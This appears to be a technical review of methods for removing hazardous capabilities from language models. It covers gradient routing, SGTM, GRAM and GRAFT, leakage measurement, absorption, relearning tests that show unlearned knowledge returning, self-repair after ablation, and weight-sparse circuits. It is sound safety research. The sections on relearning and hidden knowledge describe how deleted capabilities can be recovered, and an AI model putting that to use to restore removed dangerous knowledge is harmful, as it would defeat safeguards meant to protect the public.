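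A smaller GRAM experiment shows how much a model can learn from retain data alone. Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories with 48 topics and restricted four of them. A filtered model that had never seen stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" predicted them as well as the ordinary model had after 65% of its training. GRAM with the module for that category deleted matched the ordinary model at 61% of its training. What a model learns from other stories can explain nearly all of the capability that remained after deletion.

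*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) closed most of the paths by freezing the original model. Its method, GRAFT, applies routing after pretraining, to behaviour the model learns during reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. It adds two sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, alongside every MLP. Each example updates both adapters unless an automatic check flags it as unwanted, in which case it updates only the forget adapter. Separate training steps run with the forget adapter off, for the same reason as in SGTM.

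GRAFT freezes the embeddings, attention, normalization and original MLPs, so no training example, labelled or not, can change them. For the same reason, GRAFT can't remove anything the original model had already learned. Unflagged examples of the unwanted behaviour can still update the retain adapter, and useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

GRAFT also revealed a complication with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If a designer halves all of a region's gradients, the estimate halves too, and the weights move almost as far as before. Ward and colleagues therefore estimate the size from the pre-routing gradients. As a result, although a flagged example can't push the retain adapter in any direction, it still affects how far the adapter moves in response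 to other examples.

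## How much is learned outside the region, and what limits it?

Shilov and colleagues found that very little capability spread outside the routed region in small bilingual models trained with SGTM, although even strict masking leaves several paths out. In one run of their largest model, the weights left after deletion had about as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would gain from 1 in every 150 tokens of the unlabelled Spanish text.

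### Counting leaked tokens

A loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Shilov and colleagues convert it into an amount of training text. They train a series of ordinary models on all the retain data plus increasing amounts of forget data, which gives a curve of forget loss against forget tokens. They then train a model with SGTM, which keeps labelled forget examples from updating the retain weights, and delete its forget region. The point on the curve with the same forget loss shows how many forget tokens would have taught an ordinary model equally well. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run:

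Leakage = |F_ordinary| / |F_unlabelled|, where ℓ(θ_ordinary) = ℓ(θ_SGTM)

|F_ordinary| and |F_unlabelled| are the two amounts of forget data, θ_ordinary and θ_SGTM are the two trained models, and ℓ is the loss on forget text. Both models train on the same retain data. Finding an exact match would mean training a new model for every candidate amount, so the researchers interpolate linearly between the two nearest ordinary models.

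In one example, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the SGTM model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second token count to the first, about 0.007.

Data filtering always scores 1. It means removing the labelled forget text and training an ordinary model on the rest, including all the forget text the filter missed. The filtered model is its own matching ordinary model, so the two token counts are equal.

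The ratio is based on token counts, so it doesn't measure ability. Filtered models' Spanish loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories, so models seem to learn the most from the earliest tokens. The 965,000 tokens are only 0.13% of the Spanish text, but an ordinary model would probably get much more than 0.13% of its Spanish ability from them.

The measurement could also overstate or understate leakage. It includes all the Spanish knowledge in the surviving weights, even what the embeddings learned from labelled stories, because text in both languages updates the embeddings in this experiment. This would overstate the leakage from unlabelled text. To make models of different sizes easier to compare, the researchers also left out the logit biases they had used in the biology experiment. Without these biases, deletion can raise the Spanish loss by more than the lost knowledge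 explains, which would understate leakage.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The training data were simple children's stories in English (466 million tokens) and a machine translation of them into Spanish (718 million tokens). The Spanish version has more tokens because the tokenizer, built mainly for English, splits Spanish words into more pieces. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and its forget region contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. Shilov and colleagues removed the labels from a chosen share of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets.

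Leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. At the 40% level, even a leakage of 0.02 would be equivalent to fewer than 6 million tokens, whereas a filter using the same labels would have let through 287 million.

The team's other comparisons did use the logit biases and gave the same result. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at every rate of missing labels above zero, but its English was somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was roughly what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training, and its Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model that had seen no Spanish stories.

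They also tested labels that wrongly marked some English stories as Spanish. SGTM's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was largest when 40 to 80% of the Spanish stories were correctly labeled. When all of them were, filtering could remove Spanish just as well.

This was an easy test in two respects. First, Spanish made up 61% of the training tokens, so the region had about 430 million labelled tokens to learn from even when 40% of the labels were missing. Hazardous knowledge would be a tiny fraction of a real training set. Second, a model learns little Spanish from English stories, but it learns a good deal of virology from general science.

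### Does leakage shrink as models grow?

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement in models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels, and the researchers suggest that SGTM becomes more effective with scale. But other things changed along with model size. The last three columns of this table follow from the dimensions they published.

| Model | Training steps | Share of MLP neurons in the forget region | Parameters in the forget region | Share of all parameters in token embeddings |
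|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 3,989 | 12.5% | 0.11 million | 83% |
| 18M | 9,204 | 6.3% | 0.25 million | 72% |
| 34M | 17,484 | 4.2% | 0.54 million | 57% |
| 64M | 33,120 | 3.1% | 1.18 million | 40% |

The models and their training data both grew about eightfold, and so did the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens at any given rate. If every model had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens outside its region, leakage would still have fallen about eightfold, because that number would be divided by eight times as many unlabelled tokens. Shilov and colleagues contrast their trend with data poisoning, where the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, but a constant number of leaked tokens would also produce a falling leakage ratio.

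The forget region was fixed at one head and 64 neurons per block, but larger models have wider blocks and more of them, so the region's parameters increased about tenfold. Its share of the whole model's parameters rose slightly, from 1.4% to 1.8%, although its share of the transformer blocks' parameters fell. The larger models may have leaked less partly because their regions could hold more Spanish.

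The embeddings could also explain the trend, since training on Spanish stories could update them. They made up most of the smallest model but only two fifths of the largest, so the main place where Spanish could be learned outside the region was a smaller share of the larger models. Blocking Spanish updates to the embeddings at every model size would show how much this matters.

Roland and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with GRAM, which adds a removable module for each restricted subject. After the modules were deleted, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on those subjects. Models trained on filtered data did too, so the trend isn't specific to routing. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which other text can teach, while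 larger models depend more on text about the subject itself. They add in a blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. The experiment doesn't test whether leakage from unlabelled data falls with scale, because every example had a label.

### How absorption could limit leakage

Unlabelled Spanish stories can update every weight, so something other than the masks must be keeping most of the Spanish in the forget region. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as the explanation in 2024. It has three steps:

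1. Training a region on a limited set of labelled examples creates features that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features also take part in predictions on related examples without labels, and reduce the errors on them.
3. Because the errors are smaller, the rest of the network has less to learn from those examples.

A network with two weights shows how this could work. Let r be a weight that survives deletion and f a weight in the forget region. The network's ability in Spanish is r + f, and its target is 1. Both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. On an unlabelled example, both weights are active, so they have the same gradient and rise by the same amount. A labelled example changes only f.

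| Training | r (survives) | f (deleted) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled Spanish only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labelled Spanish until f reaches 0.9, then unlabelled Spanish | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with f switched off for unlabelled Spanish | 1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the labelled examples have already removed nine tenths of the error, and the two weights share the remaining tenth. In the third row, f can't reduce the error on unlabelled examples, so r learns everything from scratch.

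The order of training matters. If the unlabelled examples came first, r would reach 0.5, and there would be no error left to correct when the labelled examples came. Absorption limits what the surviving weights learn from then on, but doesn't remove what they have already learned.

The example also shows why open paths don't always lead to large leaks. The activation penalty on the toy neuron described earlier meant the network could lower its loss by doing the same work elsewhere. Gradient routing adds no such penalty, so once f does the work, no term in the loss pushes that work back into r. Some leakage is usual, since r rarely ends at exactly zero, but the amount can be small.

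### The evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text to test how far the effect of routing a single word would spread. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They checked which tokens' unembedding vectors pointed most nearly along that dimension. Forms of "California" came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

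This supports the first step, since the dimension came to represent more than the routed word. It provides little evidence about the third step, because the experiment didn't test whether the model also represented California elsewhere. The related tokens could also have aligned with the dimension simply because places that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar unembedding vectors.

Partial labelling tests more directly whether the rest of the network learns less. Cloud and colleagues varied the share of labelled forest stories in their Expand, Route, Ablate experiment. Whenever some labels were missing, deleting the added neurons raised the loss on forest stories by more than data filtering did, even after brief retraining on 64 forest stories. Absorption would explain this result, but general damage to the network may also have contributed, since the method harmed performance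 on ordinary stories in proportion to how much data it routed. Negative learning rates, if any were used, would also raise the loss on forest stories.

Cloud and colleagues found further support in a small grid world where a network learned to walk to diamonds or ghosts. The network had a separate expert, or sub-network, for each target. When an episode was labelled with the target reached, they updated only the matching expert. Otherwise they updated the whole network. With labels for 5% of episodes, the diamond expert alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. However, they also used the labelled episodes to train a gate that sets how much each expert contributes. The gate could therefore direct unlabelled episodes to the right expert, which the two-weight example cannot do.

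Cloud and colleagues tested an earlier design, DEMix, by giving each layer one MLP for labelled forest stories (the forest expert) and another for everything else (the general expert). The two MLPs never took part in the same forward pass, so the forest expert could not reduce the errors on unlabelled forest stories, as in the third row of the table. Unless every forest story had a label, the design failed, and removing the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The general expert had trained on all the ordinary stories as well as the unlabelled forest ones, and had become better at forest stories than the forest expert.

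This fits the second step of absorption, but DEMix has other disadvantages. Its experts share no MLP, so each has to learn basic language by itself. When Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories with complete labels, it did only as well on general stories as an ordinary model that had completed 25% of its training. A cleaner test would be to train two SGTM models that differ only in whether the forget region is on for unlabelled examples.

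Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with complete labels, ran it on test stories in both languages without masks, and computed the gradient for each story. They divided each gradient's size by the size of the weights to compare regions with different numbers of parameters.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Spanish stories | Larger relative gradients in the forget region |
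| English stories | Larger relative gradients in the retain weights |
| Forget region | Much larger gradients from Spanish than from English |
| Retain weights | Similar gradients from both, slightly larger from English |

The researchers say the first three results confirm absorption. The last suggests that an unlabelled Spanish story would move the retain weights almost as far as an English one. This seems to conflict with the losses, which showed little Spanish in those weights with up to 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Updates from different stories could partly cancel, for example, or improve skills that both languages use.

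The two-weight example is another reason not to rely on gradient size. In its second row, r and f have equal gradients on every unlabelled example, but absorption still works because the remaining error is small. The gradient study also used a finished model that had never trained on unlabelled Spanish. Measuring the cumulative change in the retain weights during training with missing labels would test the explanation more directly.

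### Missing labels at a larger scale

Roland and colleagues provide the strongest later support for absorption. They removed half the labels from the training data of a model with 400 million parameters and kept all of GRAM's modules on for unlabelled text. After deletion, the model was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. For a filtered model with the same labels, the figure was 85%. GRAM was slightly worse than the filtered model on general text, at 96% compared with 99%.

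They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen base model. With complete labels, LoRA removed capabilities about as well as GRAM, which makes it a fairer comparison than DEMix. With half the labels missing, LoRA reached 85%, the same as filtering. The base model learned from the unlabelled text before the adapters existed, so the adapters couldn't reduce its errors. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they haven't tested that explanation directly.

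The 60% figure isn't comparable to a leakage of 0.007, because it measures the ability that remains, including anything the model learned from general text, and because half the labelled batches from restricted subjects updated the core by design. On children's stories, a GRAM model whose core never learned from the restricted topics still reached 69% on them after deletion, compared with 89% when every restricted batch updated the core.

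Much less remains after removal when the other training data don't teach the same thing. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) extends the Memorization Sinks design by giving each source, such as a single article, its own combination of removable neurons. Switching off an article's neurons largely removed the facts that appeared only in that article.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) offers a hint of absorption in more realistic text. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on Wikipedia, applying SGTM in between 0 and 100% of the training steps. With more SGTM, the models' representations of biology articles became more distinct from those of other articles. Representations of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the rest, though three to four times less. SGTM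 had treated these articles the same as the rest, so Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the region absorbed unlabelled biology in them. Their measurements compare whole articles, so they can't show which knowledge moved or where it went.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence isn't fully independent. Cloud also co-wrote the SGTM and GRAM papers, and Wybitul was a main contributor to the original gradient routing paper.

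Wybitul and colleagues always put the ordinary training steps before the SGTM steps. They expected that mixing the two would separate biology substantially even with few SGTM steps, because of absorption. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) started masking very late, applying SGTM's masking rule to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. With masking alone, the original experts still scored 68.4% on the target knowledge. The masks stopped new target data from changing those experts but didn't affect the knowledge already there, and moving it out required additional mechanisms.

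Label errors are another likely limit. In the bilingual and GRAM experiments, the researchers chose which labels to remove, so the unlabelled examples closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, such as a dangerous technique described in ordinary engineering terms. If such a text doesn't activate the features in the forget region, the region can't reduce the model's prediction error on it, and the surviving weights will learn it. Roland and colleagues list this kind of label error as an open question.

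## What capability is left after the region is deleted?

After deleting a region, researchers usually measure the model's loss on forget text. A high loss is weak evidence that the capability is gone. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it also rises when the model still ranks the right technical word above other technical words but gives all of them far too little probability.

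Suppose the right next word is "enzyme", the only other candidates are "ribosome" and "house", and deletion has lowered the logits of both biological words. The table compares a model that still ranks "enzyme" above "ribosome" with one that doesn't.

| | Knows which word fits | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "house", "enzyme", "ribosome" | 0, −6, −10 | 0, −6, −6 |
| Loss | 6.00 | 6.00 |
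| Loss after adding 12 to both biological logits | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The first model has kept its knowledge, but the two losses don't show it until someone corrects the logits.

### Calibration and its limits

The logit biases that Shilov and colleagues fitted after training make this correction, which they call calibration. Each of the 50,257 tokens has one bias, the same in every context, and the researchers train only these biases to minimize

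ℓ_forget + 100 · ℓ_retain

Such a bias can make "enzyme" more likely everywhere but can't teach the model where the word belongs. The biases were fit on both kinds of text for every model, even filtered models that had never seen the forget data.

Because of the factor of 100, which protects ordinary text, a correction that lowers the biology loss by 1 nat isn't worth making if it raises the loss on ordinary text by more than 0.01 nats. Some suppression can therefore remain after calibration. Suppression that operates only in biological contexts can also remain, because the biases don't depend on context.

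A few tokens with extreme losses can also raise the average, as happened in GPT-2 XL without its LayerNorms. If 99 tokens have a loss of 2 and one has a loss of 102, the average is 3, the same as if every token had a loss of 3. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues plotted the calibrated loss of each token in the biology test articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, but no long tail of extreme ones. So a few extreme losses don't explain its high average, but mild suppression of many biological words could produce a similar plot.

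The original form of gradient routing gives a specific reason to expect suppression. In the forest-story experiment, Cloud and colleagues used mask weights as low as −0.75 on the original neurons. This trained those neurons to make words such as "tree" less likely, while the added neurons made them more likely. Deleting the added neurons leaves only the neurons that make those words less likely. Cloud and colleagues worried that this "tug of war" explained their results, but preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. The model left after deletion had a lower loss on the routed words, and a higher loss on the rest of the forest stories, than a model trained only on the other stories.

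The higher loss on the rest may partly reflect damaged grammar. Cloud and colleagues printed two continuations from each model of a story about "a big oak tree". The model trained without forest stories wrote fluently, but one of its continuations made the oak a shiny character named Bob who goes shopping for thread. The model with the deleted region wrote broken English, including "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch". It seems to have retained some associations with oaks but lost some of its ability to form sentences. Two samples are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a model can have a high loss on a subject even when it retains some information about it.

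### When the region holds more than the target

Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment shows that the loss measured immediately after deletion can be misleading. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of a set of biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They then deleted the neurons to which they had routed 20 virology-related tokens and repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text. After the repair, they retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts and recorded the lowest loss it reached on others from the set.

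| Test text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology texts, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deleting the region hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology. This is leakage in the reverse direction, because general computation had ended up in the region meant for virology. The masks limited where 20 tokens could be learned, but every other token could still train the region's neurons. The region was also active in every forward pass, so the rest of the network came to rely on it.

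The repair used about 4.2 million tokens, or 0.03% of the number used in the original training. That is far too few to teach a model English again, so most of its general ability must have survived in the remaining weights, which only had to adjust to the missing neurons. The increase of 1.939 therefore came more from disruption than from lost ability.

About nine tenths of the increase in the model's loss on the biology texts disappeared after repair and retraining, which suggests that deletion had disrupted much of its knowledge of biology without erasing it. The published figures don't separate the effect of the repair from that of the two biology texts.

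Cloud and colleagues take the remaining gap, +0.182 against +0.032, as evidence that they had localized and robustly removed virology capabilities. The gap is nearly as large when the routed tokens are excluded, so it extends beyond the words they chose. However, they repaired the model on millions of tokens of web text and then retrained it on only two biology texts. That difference alone might explain why ordinary text recovered better.

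Experimenters could settle this with a control: training the same network without routing, deleting the same neurons, then repairing and retraining it in the same way. Cloud and colleagues ran a similar control for the small forest-story model, where deleting the added neurons had a negligible effect when the model was trained without routing, but they report none for the larger model. They also don't compare the larger model with one trained without the WMDP texts, so we can't tell what share of its knowledge of those texts an increase of 0.182 represents.

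### Why hidden knowledge comes back quickly

Relearning tests try to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge by briefly retraining the model on data it was meant to forget. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the model should need little training to use it again.

A small example shows why. Suppose a network's output for fact i is g·kᵢ, where the weight kᵢ stores the fact and all facts share the weight g. The correct output is 1 for every fact, and training has set every weight to 1. One unlearning method sets g to 0, which blocks the output for every fact but leaves the stored facts intact. Another erases the facts by setting each kᵢ to 0. Both methods make every output 0, so testing the outputs can't distinguish them. Each network is then retrained on fact 1 only, in very small steps.

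| | Shared weight g set to 0 | Every kᵢ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for fact 1 after retraining | 1 | 1 |
| Output for fact 2, which retraining never included | 0.79 | 0 |

In the first network, learning fact 1 raises g, which also brings back fact 2. Testing only fact 1 would not distinguish the two networks, because both learned it during retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They define removal strictly. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, U has fully removed the answer only if

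I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, but if it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a language model. Deeb and Roger therefore split a set of independent facts into two groups, apply unlearning to both, retrain on one group and test on the other.

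The experiments mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Unlearning used plain text, retraining used 628 multiple-choice questions, and testing used 157 others. Some questions asked for the years of major 20th-century events, and others came from WMDP or MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The experiments compared three unlearning methods: raising the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text, training on wrong answers, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

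RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on forget text. It minimizes

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is what it was before unlearning, and x_f and x_r are forget and retain text. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length one, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect the activations on retain text.

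Deeb and Roger give the unlearned model and the original model the same retraining, then measure recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions divided by the original's. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods when they reduced performance elsewhere by at most 5%. The ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model that knows nothing can still guess one answer in four correctly. If the original model scored 60%, for example, complete removal would still give a recovery of about 42%. Even so, 88% is far more than guessing could explain.

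They also tested the method on a model that they knew still contained the unlearned information. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them hadn't changed. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

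The test can miss hidden knowledge if each fact has its own equivalent of g, because retraining on one fact would then not restore the others. The test also requires facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that retraining on data unrelated to the forgotten subject almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with the RMU or LLMU method. Unrelated data can't teach the missing facts, so most of that knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

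### Relearning biology after SGTM

These 2024 results concern methods that alter a finished model. Gradient routing and SGTM act during pretraining, and SGTM has done much better in relearning tests. Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology region from their Wikipedia model, then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They measured how long each model took to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

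| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology articles removed) | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter (related subjects removed too) | 350 | 92 million |

The comparison with RMU shows that SGTM does more than disrupt a few layers. In that comparison, RMU made 250 small updates to only the MLP weights of three layers in a trained 16-layer model, so most of what the model had learned about biology was probably still there.

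Filtered models are a more demanding comparison than RMU. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time usually lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would count as slow. A filtered model provides one, since it has learned the subject only from text the filter missed. SGTM needed about as much biology text to relearn the subject as the filtered models did. It needed 92 million tokens, roughly two thirds of all the biology text in the dataset. SGTM took 350 steps and the weak filter took 325, a gap less than one seventh the size of SGTM's improvement over RMU. That is too small to support a claim that SGTM removes biology more deeply than the weak filter.

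SGTM ended up worse on general subjects than either filtered model, and this general weakness could also slow relearning. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen so that their loss on general subjects was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's for only about the first 100 steps.

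SGTM's biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may have removed some biology knowledge only superficially. One possible reason is that the forget region was always on when the model trained on labelled biology, so the remaining weights had little training on such text without it. A few steps of fine-tuning could correct that, as the repair did in the 0.7-billion-parameter model. If so, part of SGTM's higher biology loss immediately after deletion was due to disruption rather than lost knowledge.

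The SGTM model and the weakly filtered model recovered at about the same rate. The SGTM paper suggests that SGTM's structure interferes with relearning, but the weakly filtered model has no such structure. A simpler explanation is that both models had to relearn most of the biology.

The step counts also depend on the fine-tuning procedure. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and restored full accuracy after trying many learning rates and training lengths. Tuning the procedure as carefully against SGTM might bring its count below 350 steps, though it might also lower the counts for the filtered models.

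### Compensation without any retraining

A network can also make up for a deleted part immediately, without any change to its weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

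Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

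Part of the compensation comes from LayerNorm. Suppose only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after the head. If S is the LayerNorm's divisor before ablation and S′ is the divisor afterwards, the right token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream's vector and makes S′ smaller than S. Let the logit be 10, the head's direct effect 0.5 and S/S′ 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has made up for more than a third of the loss.

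Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure rough. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resampled activations and every time with zero ablation, which is also the type of ablation performed by deleting a routed region.

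Rescaling doesn't require a second copy of the capability. As with GPT-2's confidence neurons, changing the divisor affects the model's confidence but not how it ranks the tokens, apart from the effect of LayerNorm's learned shift. If deletion has made a wrong token the most likely one, rescaling can't make the model rank the right token first again.

Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write, which can also make an ablation's effect smaller without any copy of the ablated component. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron appears to repair 0.7 of the damage only because it no longer subtracts 0.7.

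Backup heads are different because they can perform the missing head's function. When GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, some heads copy the name, and some later heads start copying it if the first ones are ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads also copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the first heads normally read, the backup heads began copying names, which shows that the ability was already in their weights and that the earlier heads' output had suppressed it.

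An experimenter can separate these mechanisms by holding parts of the network at their pre-ablation values. If the logit partly recovers when only the LayerNorm divisor is free to change, rescaling caused that part of the recovery. If it recovers further when a later component is also free to change, the experimenter can then check whether that component has started raising the answer's logit or has stopped lowering it.

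*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a more recent paper on self-repair, cites both of these studies. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies damaged inputs rather than damaged networks. To test whether recovery depends on particular heads, it makes some or all of a layer's eight heads attend equally to every token so far.

When a dangerous capability is deleted, a backup component outside the region is a leak because it restores the capability without retraining. Rescaling alone is less worrying because it only amplifies what deletion left behind. The loss after deletion includes both effects. Relearning tests start from that loss, so they measure what further training can recover after any self-repair.

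## Does weight sparsity confine computation to the small circuits it reveals?

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network may have but, unlike gradient routing, doesn't fix in advance where a capability should sit. Researchers look afterwards for the few connections that carry out a given behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found some circuits small enough to draw in full. The sparsity constraint is met if almost every weight is zero, which can be checked by counting. Whether it also confines the computation depends on whether the small circuit performs the behaviour the same way the whole network does. Later studies suggest that sparse training makes a network's parts easier to read, but that the usual way of extracting a circuit can produce a computation the full network never performs.

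### How the training and the pruning work

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with eight layers, on Python code. After every optimizer step, they kept only the largest-magnitude entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They let every weight be nonzero at first, then lowered the limit over the first half of training until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes its magnitude larger than that of a kept weight. They also mildly restricted activations, letting about a quarter be nonzero at each point in the network.

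A neuron with few connections can read from or write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This discourages superposition, in which the network spreads one concept over many dimensions.

To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with a single or double quote, matching the one that opened it. A node is one neuron, one attention channel (a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector), or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

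Pruning gives each node i a mask parameter τᵢ and replaces its activation xᵢ with

H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · x̄ᵢ

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A node with a negative τᵢ is therefore mean-ablated, on every prompt and at every token. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimize

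task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. H is flat on both sides of its step and so has no useful gradient, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a chosen task loss, usually 0.15.

Pruning is thus a kind of training that learns masks instead of weights. The team ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings, then rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to fit the task. They wrote that it was unclear whether this adjustment was principled.

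### What the team found

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models.

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it can still do the task when every other node is mean-ablated. This is weak evidence by itself, because pruning optimizes for sufficiency. To test necessity, they mean-ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, and the models became much worse at the tasks. That counts against a complete second copy of the computation elsewhere, which would have let the network still do the tasks. But a circuit with missing parts would also pass this test. If it contained the nodes that recognize a quote mark but lacked some of those that carry the information to the end of the string, ablating it would still break the behaviour.

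The string-closing circuit is the clearest example. One neuron in the first MLP layer activates on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing quote. The circuit as drawn has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers are confident that the model works this way on their task.

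A harder test used a bracket-counting circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. The circuit distinguishes a flat list from a nested one by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the full model does the same, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment should make it use too many. Both attacks worked, and the team confirmed the first on the unpruned model. Pruning had not optimized for these mistakes, so they are better evidence than a low task loss that the circuit matches the network. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

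Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and the team has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the drawbacks terrible but values being certain that the interactions between parts really are sparse.

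### What the sparsity rule leaves free

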